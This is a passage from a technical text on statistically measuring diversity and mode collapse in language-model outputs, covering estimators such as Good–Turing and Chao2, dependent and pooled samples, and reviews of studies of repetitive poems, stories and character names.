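A filter's effect is less visible in long responses, which rarely repeat exactly even when the model has few choices at each step. The loss of diversity is easier to see in individual words.

In *Lost in Sampling*, Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026) measured how often a sampling filter lets a model produce a given word. They chose 100 words ranked between 10,000 and 40,000 in frequency on the web, such as "crimson" and "folly", and found ten passages for each in books published before 1919. They gave a model the 256 tokens before the word and checked whether the filter would have let the model produce it. A word made of several tokens counts as reachable only if all of them pass the filter. The Word Coverage Score is the share of the 1,000 passages in which the word is reachable.

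| Model | Settings | Score | Words unreachable in all ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | p = 0.9, T = 0.7 | 0.230 | 31% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, base | p = 0.95, k = 64, T = 1.0 | 0.173 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | p = 0.95, T = 0.7 | 0.160 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | p = 0.8, k = 20, T = 0.7 | 0.144 | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | p = 0.8, k = 20, T = 0.7 | 0.124 | 48% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, instruction-tuned | p = 0.95, k = 64, T = 1.0 | 0.059 | 57% |

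These settings are at or close to the default or recommended values. A significant share of the passages remained unreachable even at T = 1.5. The two Gemma models have the same tokenizer and settings, so the difference between them comes from tuning. Across all matched pairs and settings, tuning had a much smaller effect, with average scores of 0.290 for base models and 0.277 for tuned ones.

Awad and colleagues call the unreachable words "erased". They describe their results as a lower bound on the loss, because a low temperature can make a word much rarer even when a filter leaves it reachable. But ten passages can't show that a model never uses a word, since the word may be reachable in another passage. Each passage also has many acceptable continuations, and the test checks only the one the author chose. A model with a low score may therefore still have a varied vocabulary, although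 the score does show that a sample drawn under these settings can't contain many of the words a human writer used, however many responses someone collects.

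## Repeated prompts and dependent samples

Some common ways of collecting a sample make the responses depend on one another or mix several distributions, which a change of temperature does not do. In such samples, f1, the novelty rate and β can be badly wrong.

### Separate calls with one prompt

Separate calls with the same prompt and fixed settings come closest to i.i.d. sampling, as long as each whole response counts as one draw. The tokens within a response depend heavily on one another, but this doesn't make the responses dependent on each other.

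A service may also make random choices before it answers, such as which web pages to retrieve. These are harmless if the service makes them again for every call, because they are then part of the draw. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) tested this on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They sent each of 200 prompts 50 times per service and country, for a total of 60,000 responses. Two responses to the same request named a different first item 32% of the time. Their similarity didn't depend on the time between them, and exact repeats were rare, so there was no sign of drift or of stored answers. The collection took four days, and they make no claim about longer periods.

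Independent samples can still be nearly identical. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. I.i.d. draws from a distribution concentrated on 42 would give the same result, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that such models don't sample from distributions at all. The model samples from its own distribution rather than the one the prompt requested, and the estimators describe the model's own distribution.

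### Words that cluster inside responses

Counting words instead of whole responses causes a problem. A character's name may appear six times in one story and in no other, so it adds a type without adding a singleton.

An invented collection has 100 stories of 200 words each. In the whole collection, 240 words appear exactly once, but 600 appear in only one story, because some words repeat within a story. The Good–Turing estimate based on the 240 words is 240/20,000, or 0.012, which suggests 2.4 new words in the next story. The 600 words give a better estimate of 600/100, or about six new words.

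Counting responses instead of appearances, the remedy described earlier for repeated phrases, also gives a version of Chao1 known as Chao2, which Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, review. For M responses, let Q1 be the number of types found in exactly one response and Q2 the number found in exactly two. The estimated minimum number of types is

D + [(M − 1)/M] × Q1²/(2Q2).

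For the stories, this is 2,713, while Chao1 gives 2,080. The derivation again uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but replaces each type's probability per draw with its probability of appearing in a response. The responses must be independent, but the words within a response can depend on each other, because each expected count is a sum of separate terms, one for each type.

Chao and Colwell's variance formula gives a standard error of 78 here. The true standard error is probably larger, because words on the same subject tend to appear together.

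Clustering also lowers the estimate of β based on singletons. In the example, f1/D is 0.12, but if we record the curve only at the end of each story, its slope on logarithmic axes is about Q1/D, or 0.30. A line fitted to those points avoids the bias.

### Several prompts in one sample

Suppose ten prompts each have 20 equally likely answers, and no two prompts share an answer. If someone sends each prompt 100 times, finishing one prompt before starting the next, the pooled responses contain about 20 types after 100 responses and 199 after 1,000. A power law through the counts at the ends of the ten blocks has β = 1, which implies that new answers will keep appearing at the same rate, even though nearly all 200 have already appeared.

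If the responses are shuffled, the curve instead reaches about 79 types after 100 responses and is nearly flat by 1,000. There are about six singletons, so the estimated novelty rate is about 0.006. This estimate is correct for another response to one of the same ten prompts, but the first response to an eleventh prompt would certainly be new.

The bias reverses when there are many prompts and few responses to each. A thousand such prompts, each sent once, would give 1,000 singletons and an estimated novelty rate of 1. That rate does not measure how soon the model repeats itself on any one prompt.

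Chao2's counting method can also help here, with the prompt as the sampling unit. All 199 types in the first example appear under only one prompt, so the next prompt should add about 20 new types (199/10). This estimate is valid only if the prompts are a random sample of the prompts of interest.

Even small changes in wording can create a mixture. Jang and colleagues compared a fixed prompt with paraphrases of it on five open-ended survey tasks and four open models. Paraphrasing raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average, or about 2.7 times as many effective types. Changing spacing and punctuation raised it by only 0.01 nats. The ten wordings in the ChatGPT joke experiment may therefore have added some variety that no single wording would have produced.

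Pooling different services has a similar effect. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every response. Perplexity never mentioned it and named the same three other sports every time. Fifty responses from Perplexity would give an estimated novelty rate of zero, but the first response from ChatGPT would still add Kambala.

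### Lists in one response

Asking for 20 items in one response is cheaper than making 20 calls, but a list rarely repeats an item. Even an answer the model strongly prefers appears only about once per list, so it can make up at most about 5% of the occurrences. This limit rises if the researcher discards invalid items. In KnowSum's theorem lists, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged about 15 valid names per list, and the Pythagorean theorem, which appeared in every list, made up 6.5% of the valid names.

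In a simple model of what happens below the ceiling, the language model draws answers repeatedly with the probabilities it would use in separate calls, and writes down each answer only the first time, until it has listed 20. If those probabilities follow a power law with α = 1.5, this takes about 55 draws, so an answer with probability p is on the list with probability of about 1 − exp(−55p).

| Rank of answer | Share of separate responses | Share of lists containing it | Share of all list items |
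|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 14% | 99.9% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 85% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 49% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 0.43% | 21% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.038% | 2.1% | 0.10% |

Between ranks 1 and 5, the Zipf exponent measured from the lists would be about 0.1 instead of 1.5. From the lists alone, the top five answers would look almost equally common, with no sign that one dominates.

The frequencies of the rare answers keep the right exponent, but each rare answer is about 2.8 times as common as in separate responses, because 55 draws yield only 20 occurrences. Over many lists, β is therefore still 1/α, or 0.67. But for the same number of occurrences, the lists contain about twice as many types as separate responses do, and f1 and the novelty rate are also about twice as high.

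The errors are larger with few lists. A single list consists entirely of singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate is 1 whatever the distribution. In this example, only about 12 of the 20 items on a second list would be new, and a separate call would produce a new answer with probability 0.25. Chao2 doesn't remove the problem, because Q1 equals f1 when no list repeats an item. Q1 divided by the number of lists predicts new items per list, not the probability that a separate call produces a new answer.

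Real lists can also differ from separate calls in ways that this model leaves out. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five target distributions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and compared its answers with the targets. The total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap, averaged 0.52 when each call produced one answer and 0.03 when a single call produced a list of examples. Those lists could repeat an answer, so a ban on repeats doesn't explain the difference. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can balance them against the target, which it can't do across separate calls.

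Studies should report list length and keep it fixed, like temperature. *Gacha Decoding* (2026), a study of methods for getting varied responses, pools lists from independent calls as one of its baselines and reports that list length was critical to that baseline's performance. Li and colleagues found that asking for 20 theorems instead of 10 tended to raise both the observed and the estimated totals. Part of that increase may come from the larger sample, since a longer list supplies more names per query.

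### Prompts that contain earlier outputs

Another approach is to ask for one response at a time and include all the earlier ones in the prompt. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) call this iterative sampling in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*. Response k comes from p(y | prompt, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁), which changes at every step.

If the prompt tells the model to avoid repeats and it does so, f1, the novelty rate and β will all be higher than they would be for separate calls. Suppose a model has only 200 possible ideas, all equally likely. In 200 responses, separate calls would produce about 126 of them, with an estimated novelty rate of 0.37. If the model avoided repeats perfectly, it would produce all 200. Every idea would then be a singleton, so β and the estimated novelty rate would both be 1, even though the next response would have to be a repeat.

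Troshin and colleagues compared the methods on grade-school math problems, where the answer is fixed but the solution can vary. They asked Qwen3-4B for five solutions per problem. Switching from separate calls to iterative sampling raised the share of distinct word sequences from 42.8% to 61.8% and that of distinct calculation steps from 33.1% to 60.0%. Writing several solutions in one response gave 68.1% distinct word sequences, but those sets were smaller (3.9 usable solutions on average, against about 4.8), which tends to raise the percentage. Average accuracy fell from 91% to 87% with iterative sampling, and from 94% to 73% for the larger Qwen3-14B, so some of the extra variety may come from wrong or badly formatted solutions.

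Telling a model to exclude one answer doesn't necessarily make it choose evenly among the rest. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. A series of such prompts could reveal the model's favorites one after another, and the resulting counts would be weak evidence of how often each appears without the instruction.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics. Each prompt included the titles of all earlier ideas and asked the model to avoid repeating them. About half of the prompts also included ten papers chosen at random from the 20 most relevant. An idea counted as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates, and the accumulation curve leveled off.

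Si and colleagues conclude that generating more ideas mostly produces repeats. This is well supported for their procedure, and the leveling off is more striking because the prompt asked for new ideas. But the curve can't be used to estimate how many distinct ideas separate calls would produce, because the input grew from no titles to thousands, and a long list of similar titles might itself have led the model to produce more similar ideas. The random papers have the opposite effect, since they add variety that a fixed prompt would lack.

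The matching rule also affects the count. Si and colleagues compared each idea with every earlier one, including the duplicates. A chain of similar ideas can therefore count as one, so the total is lower than if they had compared each idea only with those they kept. The rule can also miss near-duplicates such as "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting", whose similarity of 0.77 is just below the threshold. A β fitted to the curve would combine the effects of the model, the growing prompt and the matching rule.

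### Repetition inside a long response

A model's own output becomes part of its input, so a phrase can become more likely each time it appears. At low temperatures this can make the text loop, as in many of the long generations that Mikhaylovskiy studied.

Suppose the first 200 words of a response contain 80 singletons, and the model then repeats a ten-word sentence for another 800 words. The loop removes at most ten singletons, but f1/n falls from 0.40 to between 0.07 and 0.08. The accumulation curve is flat throughout the loop, which lowers any β fitted to the whole text. No single number can describe both the loop, where the true novelty rate is close to zero, and a new response, which would start with many new words.

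Mazzolini and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B Instruct show a related effect, in which more varied text leads to more varied continuations. They built prompts of fixed length by drawing words at random according to their frequency in English books, so some prompts contained more distinct words than others by chance. The models continued the prompts, and the researchers counted the distinct words in the first few hundred words of output. On average, this count rose linearly with the number of distinct words in the prompt.

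The random prompts rule out ordinary differences in topic and style as explanations, but not differences in the words themselves. A prompt with more distinct words usually has more rare words, which could steer the model toward a richer vocabulary. Mazzolini and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may select among patterns the model learned in training, rather than trigger a rule by which variety creates more variety.

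Their count also differs from the novelty rate because it includes output words that already appeared in the prompt. They argue that the ratio of distinct words to all words in the output approaches the novelty rate as the output gets shorter, but a one-word output always has a ratio of 1. Both models are old, and strings of random words are unlike normal prompts. The experiment shows that input variety affects the variety of a single continuation, but it provides no evidence about dependence between separate calls.

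### Cached answers and model updates

A service that stores responses and sends them again creates repeats that the model didn't generate. In the extreme case, every response in the earlier invented sample of 1,000 arrives twice. There are still 250 types but no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate falls from 0.12 to zero and Chao1 from 430 to 250.

The accumulation curve changes less. It reaches each number of types after twice as many responses, so C falls but β stays the same. A slope of about 0.48 when f1/D is zero is therefore a warning sign of caching, as are exact copies of long responses when the temperature is well above zero.

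A silent model update has the opposite effect if the new version tends to give different answers. The rate of new answers falls as the old version repeats itself, then jumps after the update, which can raise a fitted β. Immediately after the update, f1/n underestimates the chance that the next response is new, because almost all the counts come from the old version. Later it estimates that chance for a mixture of the two versions, although all further responses come from the new one.

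Retraining a model on its own outputs makes such changes systematic. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyze a theoretical system that generates candidates, keeps those that pass a check and uses them to update the generator. In their simplest version, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a kept item's probability to an undiscovered item's increases by a constant each round. If the constant is 0.5, the ratio grows 148-fold in ten rounds. Early discoveries can therefore crowd out the rest, unless each update also pulls the generator back toward a fixed distribution.

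Within one round, the draws are i.i.d. and Good–Turing works as usual. But Avestimehr and colleagues point out that it estimates the probability of drawing an item missing from the current batch, not a valid item missing from all batches so far. A batch of 100 different items would give an estimate of 1 even if all of them had appeared in earlier rounds.

### How much the number of types should vary

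Comparing the number of types, D, across several batches of the same size can reveal a hidden mixture. Mazzolini and colleagues explain that a type with probability qᵢ of appearing in a batch contributes qᵢ to the mean of D and qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) to its variance, so with independent draws the variance can't exceed the mean. For a power law, Dębowski's formula gives a variance of about 2^β − 1 times the mean, or 0.52 times when β = 0.6.

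Mixed topics add a second source of variation. Suppose that each batch follows D = k n^β and that k differs from batch to batch. The total variance is then the average variance within a topic plus

(standard deviation of k / mean of k)² × (mean of D)².

The second part grows with the square of the mean. If k typically varies by 10%, this part equals the mean at 100 types and is ten times the mean at 1,000 types. Mazzolini and colleagues found roughly this quadratic growth in 3,034 books, 50,000 Wikipedia articles, 7,137 LEGO sets and the proteins of 8,337 bacterial genomes.

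A growth process without topics can also produce variance that grows as the square of the mean. In one family of such processes, the novelty rate is proportional to D^b / n^g, so past variety can lead to more variety. When b is between 1/2 and 1, the variance grows as the mean to the power 2b. Quadratic growth therefore requires b to approach 1, and a sublinear accumulation curve then requires g to approach 1 too. The novelty rate is then proportional to D/n, as in the Pitman–Yor process for large samples.

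Among books cut off at the same length, those with more distinct words so far add more new words in the next 100. A mixture of topics would produce this relation even if a book's early vocabulary had no effect on its later novelty. If each book follows D = k n^β with its own k, its novelty rate is βD/n at every point, so a book with a large k has more distinct words before the cutoff and adds more after it.

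The average curve, the variance and the measured novelty rate therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. Separating LEGO sets by theme and genomes by biological class gave groups with different curves, which favors the hidden-topic explanation. But the variance within those groups still grew quadratically, either because the labels were too coarse or because a growth process also contributed. Mazzolini and colleagues prefer the topic explanation because it is simpler, since almost any differences between sources will produce the quadratic term.

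The variance test is still useful for checking samples from a language model, where the main concern is a hidden mixture. With 20 batches and an expected variance-to-mean ratio of 0.52, the measured ratio would usually fall between 0.24 and 0.90. A ratio of 3 would be strong evidence against i.i.d. sampling. The batches should come from different times or sessions, because shuffling all the responses before dividing them would spread any mixture evenly and hide it. The types should be whole responses, since clusters of words can raise the variance even when the responses are independent.

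### Order, resampling and later responses

Shuffling the responses is a good test of exchangeability. If their order doesn't matter, the original curve should look like a typical shuffled one. In the example with ten prompts, the original order gives about 100 types after 500 responses, but a shuffled order gives about 184. Plotting only the average shuffled curve would hide this difference, so it is better to plot both curves.

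The gaps between new types provide a more detailed test. When the novelty rate is 0.12, only about one gap in 600 should contain 50 or more repeats. Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025), in *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, compared such gaps with the predictions of an urn model equivalent to the Pitman–Yor process. The model, once fitted to the accumulation curves, also predicted the gaps in GitHub and Twitter data. It fitted a single Wikipedia page well, but Wikipedia as a whole and a large collection of books had far more long gaps than it predicted. When they simulated each page or book separately and joined the results, the long gaps appeared.

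This suggests that the gaps can reveal a series of separate sources that the accumulation curve does not show. But Santoro and colleagues could also match Wikipedia's gaps with a single process if it didn't have to match the accumulation curve, so a test should use both the gaps and the curve. Order tests also miss exchangeable mixtures, such as the earlier coin toss between two models. Only a comparison between samples can detect those mixtures.

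Error estimates should come from resampling the units that were drawn independently. These are whole responses for conclusions about one prompt and whole prompts for conclusions about prompts in general. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues resampled prompts, which matters because differences between prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how stable the responses were.

They resampled with replacement, which works for averages such as theirs but distorts frequency counts. When a response is drawn twice, its singletons become doubletons. For the invented sample of 1,000, a typical resample would contain only about 59 singletons instead of 120, and the Good–Turing estimate would fall by half. Drawing half of the responses without replacement, or leaving out one prompt at a time, avoids these artificial repeats. The spread of the resulting estimates needs rescaling before it can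 serve as a standard error for the full sample.

The most direct check is to predict later responses from earlier ones. Li and colleagues shuffled their theorem lists before dividing them, which tests the estimator but can't detect a change over time. Holding out the most recent responses tests the estimator and can also detect such a change. If another 1,000 responses added 200 new types to the invented sample, far above the Good–Toulmin interval of 54 to 126, the most likely explanation would be a change in the model, the prompt or the rule for matching types.

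## How mode collapse shows in the counts

Mode collapse can change a distribution in three ways. A few stock outputs can take probability from all the others. The tail can become steeper, so that the rarest outputs lose the largest share of their probability. Some outputs can also become unreachable, with a probability that is zero or so close to zero that no realistic sample would contain them. Each change affects a different part of the accumulation curve, and the Heaps exponent can stay the same even when the collapse is severe.

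### Stock outputs, steeper tails and unreachable outputs

Suppose a share q of responses now goes to s stock outputs, and the rest still follow the old distribution, which had D(n) = C n^β. After n responses, about (1 − q)n have come from the old distribution, so

D(n) ≈ s + C[(1 − q)n]^β.

The exponent stays the same and the prefactor is multiplied by (1 − q)^β, so on logarithmic axes the curve moves down but keeps its slope. With q = 0.9 and β = 0.6, that factor is 0.1^0.6, or about a quarter. The novelty rate at any n also falls to about a quarter, and the model needs ten times as many responses to produce the same number of other types. Estimating β from the share of types seen once doesn't reveal the change, because the singletons and the types fall by the same factor.

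A steeper tail raises the Zipf exponent and so lowers β. If some outputs become unreachable, the early part of the curve stays almost the same, but the curve levels off once the model has produced most of the outputs it can still reach.

The table compares the three, starting from an invented model whose output of rank r has a probability proportional to (r + 7.5)^(−5/3). The added 7.5 keeps the head fairly flat, so the most common output gets less than 8% of responses. In the second row, five stock outputs make up 90% of responses. The third row raises the exponent from 5/3 to 2.5 and flattens the head further to keep the most common output's share the same. The last row keeps only the 1,000 most common outputs.

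| Distribution | Types after 1,000 | After 10,000 | After 100,000 | After 1,000,000 | Slope at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before collapse | 244 | 996 | 3,990 | 15,900 | 0.60 |
| Five stock outputs | 60 | 249 | 1,001 | 3,990 | 0.60 |
| Steeper tail | 141 | 383 | 990 | 2,520 | 0.41 |
| Unreachable outputs | 209 | 622 | 990 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

After 100,000 responses, each of the three collapsed models has produced about 1,000 types. Over the next 900,000, the model with stock outputs produces about 3,000 new types, the one with the steeper tail 1,500 and the last one only 10. A single count of types therefore can't show which kind of collapse has occurred.

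A fitted line can also fail to distinguish a steeper tail from unreachable outputs. Between 1,000 and 100,000 responses, the average slope is 0.42 for the steeper tail and 0.34 for the shortened list. Only the bend in the shortened list's curve shows that nearly all of its outputs have already appeared.

### Measuring the head

The simplest measure of a collapse onto stock outputs is the share of responses that belong to the one, five or ten most common types. Another measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses are of the same type. It equals the sum of the squared type probabilities, Σ pᵢ². Its inverse is another effective number of types, but it gives less weight to rare types than the entropy-based number used earlier.

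With five stock outputs at 18% each, their squared probabilities add up to 0.162, and the tail contributes less than 0.001. The inverse of the sum is about 6, compared with 42 before the collapse. The steeper tail lowers it only to 33, and making some outputs unreachable lowers it to 39. The collision probability detects the change that β misses but responds much less to the other two. Entropy is more sensitive to the tail and gives an effective number of about 10 for the model with stock outputs.

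The natural estimate of the collision probability is the share of matching pairs in the sample, Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], where n is the sample size and cᵢ is the number of times type i appears. Common types account for most matching pairs, so a modest sample is often enough to estimate this probability. In the ChatGPT joke collection, 6.8% of all pairs are matches among the five most common jokes. The effective number of jokes therefore can't be more than about 15, however many rare ones the collection contains.

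### How training could cause each change

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving too far from its starting distribution, π₀. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the distribution that is optimal under one such penalty:

π(x) = π₀(x) exp(V(x)/τ) / Z.

Here V(x) is the reward for output x, τ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

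If the reward gives the same bonus to a few stock outputs and nothing to the rest, the probabilities of the rest all shrink by the same factor and β doesn't change. Raising the stock outputs' combined share from 10% to 90% multiplies their odds by 81, which requires a bonus of 4.4τ. A reward that favors familiar text, γ ln π₀(x), instead makes the whole distribution steeper, because the new probabilities are proportional to π₀^(1 + γ/τ). With γ/τ = 0.5, a Zipf exponent of 5/3 becomes 2.5 and β falls from 0.6 to 0.4, as in the table. Real rewards probably combine both effects.

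Under the penalty, an output that starts with some probability always keeps some, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse. However, the output can still become too rare to appear in a typical sample. For some prompts that ask for an even choice among options, Jang and colleagues report gaps of more than 14 between logits. A gap of 14 makes one option 1.2 million times as likely as the other at T = 1, and about 1,100 times as likely at T = 2. At either temperature, the less likely option would usually be missing from a sample of 100 responses, even without a sampling filter.

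The evidence that training makes outputs unreachable is also limited by the number of samples. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. With the number of samples they drew, more questions in the benchmark totals lost a verified solution than gained one. This is good evidence that some solutions became rarer, but if an output is missing from n independent responses, we can conclude only that its probability is probably below about 3/n. Wu and colleagues also found that token entropy rose in some models while their final answers became more concentrated, so measuring token entropy alone can miss a collapse in whole answers.

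*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) looks at successive stages of training. One of them, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It "aggressively downweights the tails" when the model's outputs are still varied, but does little when earlier training has already narrowed them. The paper measures diversity with the Vendi score, an effective number based on the similarity between responses. A lower score could mean a steeper tail or a tail of the same shape with less total probability, so it doesn't show that β fell. The paper also suggests that reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model can bring back suppressed outputs that earn a reward, which could happen only if the model still produced them occasionally.

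### Stock words in a million poems

The poetry study by Matthews and Hamilton is the largest test of whether models still produce rare outputs alongside stock ones. Nineteen models each wrote one poem request for every combination of 15 poetic forms and 248 topics, which gave 70,680 prompts. Sixteen of those models, all with downloadable weights, then wrote 1,130,888 poems in response.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Ministral model used it in 65%. Other favorites were each specific to one model family. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Although the prompts didn't ask for titles, 11 models gave the title "The Weight of Light" to a total of 1,219 poems.

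Matthews and Hamilton counted each word or rhyme once per poem and measured concentration as the share of these occurrences that belonged to the most common 1% of types. For content words, the share ranged from 46.3% to 61.5% across the models, compared with 24.9% in a collection of human poems. For pairs of rhyming words, it ranged from 30.7% to 49.8%, compared with 11.9% in the human poems.

The human baseline is 1,442 published poems from the Poetry Foundation. Matthews and Hamilton note that it isn't balanced by form or topic, that it is far smaller than their own collection, and that published poets are probably more inventive than most people. The size difference also biases the comparison, because the top 1% contains more types in a larger sample. In the invented model before collapse, the top 1% of observed types would hold 42% of responses after 10,000 draws and 70% after 100,000,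 even though the distribution is the same. Each language model wrote about 49 times as many poems as the human collection has, so sample size could explain much of the gap. Comparing the human poems with random samples of 1,442 poems from each model would be fairer. The bias matters less when comparing models with each other, since they all answered the same prompts, and it doesn't affect figures such as the share of poems with a particular opening.

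There are still many rare rhymes. Counting only rhymes no more than two lines apart, each model used between 3,794 and 6,929 different rhyming words, in 9,817 to 20,077 different pairs. The most common 1% is therefore about 100 to 200 pairs, and the thousands of others account for at least half of all occurrences. Larger models tended to use more rhyming words (a correlation of 0.77 with size), but these words didn't make up a significantly larger share of their vocabulary.

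Some of the tail consists of errors. OLMo models wrote "unwavsystem", apparently in place of "unwav'ring", and the Ministral models' large private vocabulary includes many French words. Some of the rhyme pairs may also be accidental, since the method matches any two line endings that rhyme.

Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy", because they can write varied poems but rarely do. The thousands of rhymes support the claim that they can. But each model answered each prompt only once, so the rare words may depend on unusual topics, and a thousand poems written from the same prompt might contain far fewer of them. The study also didn't include versions of the models from before instruction tuning, so it can't show whether the tuning moved probability to stock words, made the tail steeper or did both.

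### Lighthouses and character names

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, come closer to repeated sampling of one prompt. They sent each of five short requests, such as "Tell me a story", 1,000 times to each of four models. At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The collision probability for its titles is therefore at least 0.31, so the effective number of titles is at most 3.2, whatever the titles of the other 44%. Stories with the same title can still differ in plot and wording.

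These words were uncommon in the training stories that Hamilton and Mimno checked. They searched the data used to tune OLMo 3, one of the four models, and found 78,958 stories, of which only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. "Elias" appeared 53 times per million words in those training stories but 2,428 times per million in the generated ones. The share of stories containing at least one of the 11 words rose in later stages of tuning, from 3.0% for supervised fine-tuning to 10.9% for reinforcement learning. This suggests that tuning amplified a few outputs, but Hamilton and Mimno didn't test that by retraining the model without those stories.

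Names are convenient to count because they need little interpretation. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) uses 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. Of the 88,919 characters extracted from these stories, 57,878 had proper names. Each story in the main experiment had to include five pictograms in a given order. The main measure, the Slop Ratio, is the collision probability estimated from matching pairs.

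When the models received no special instructions, the average collision probability was 7.3%, which corresponds to about 14 equally common names. Each model used about 75 different names on average, but the most common one made up 20.9% of the characters and the top five made up 45.5%. In English, 18.0% of all characters were called Elara. Jacob, the most common name in the US birth register that the study used for comparison, accounted for 0.7%.

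Mozo Quesada and colleagues then gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them. The favorite name's share fell to 7.9% and the number of different names rose to 154, so the models could produce many other names. But new favorites appeared, such as Hemlock in stories by Gemma. The part of the collision probability that came from previously uncommon names rose from about 0.002 to 0.014. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect and attribute it to the model shifting to new favorites.

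Much of this rise could come from redistributing the banned names' share among the remaining names. Suppose the banned names had held 60% of the characters, which is plausible since the top five held 45.5%. If the model spread that share over its other names in proportion to their old frequencies, each would become 2.5 times as common. Their contribution to the collision probability would then be about six times as large, close to the observed rise. Llama 3.3 70B is a clearer case of a new dominant name. It rarely named its characters at first, but after receiving the list it used the name Zorvath 78 times.

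The most effective method cut the average collision probability to 0.4%. It had the model propose five sets of names with stated probabilities, and usually rejected sets containing a name that was already common. Proposing several sets without rejecting any achieved most of this reduction, lowering the probability by 89%. The 0.4% figure treats Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. Counting only the first part of each name raises the collision probability to 1.0% and lowers the effective number of names from 250 to 100. Because the method tracks earlier choices, its stories aren't independent draws.

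### Lists of unrelated words

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, measured how concentrated models' word choices were in the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten unrelated words. They collected at least 120 valid lists per temperature (0.9, 1.0 and 1.2) from each of six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then pooled each model's lists across temperatures. On average, a model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families.

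This share understates how alike the lists are, because a word normally appears only once per list. If the count includes only the seven words per list that the test scores, each of the top ten words appeared in about 18% of lists on average.

CreativityNeuro changes a model's weights without further training. It increases weights that are important for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise". It cut the top-ten share by 10.2 percentage points and raised entropy by 0.59 nats, which multiplies the effective number of words by about 1.8. A competing method that adjusts the model's internal activations cut the share to 18.9%. CreativityNeuro also lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge by about three points.

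The two figures suggest that CreativityNeuro changed more than the top ten words' share of probability. The reported 10% rise in entropy implies a starting value of about 5.9 nats. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the top ten words to the others, without changing the proportions within either group, would raise entropy by only about 0.3 nats. The other words must therefore have become more numerous or more evenly distributed. This calculation uses averages across the six models, so it may not hold for each one. An accumulation curve for each model would show whether the slope had also changed.

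### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* measures concentration by converting responses into vectors and averaging the similarity between pairs, so it doesn't need to sort responses into types. The study collected 26,070 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each question 50 times at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9.

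For the 25 models in the main analysis, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average. They would all come from one model if the models had nothing in common, and from about 22 if they were a random draw from the pool.

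The similarity scores are hard to interpret because answers to the same question resemble each other even when they express different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* uses answers to different questions as a reference, with similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but acknowledges that this isn't a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, with 20% to 32% of pairs scoring above 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of all pairs scored above 0.8 with min-p filtering at T = 2. That share is still higher, but the excess is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

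An average similarity also doesn't determine the number of ideas. Suppose answers with different ideas have an average similarity of 0.71 and the overall average is 0.80. If answers that share an idea average 0.90, the collision probability is 0.47 and the effective number of ideas is about two. If they average 0.82, the collision probability is 0.82 and the effective number is 1.2. We can't work out the number of rare ideas from either calculation, and 50 responses would contain few of them.

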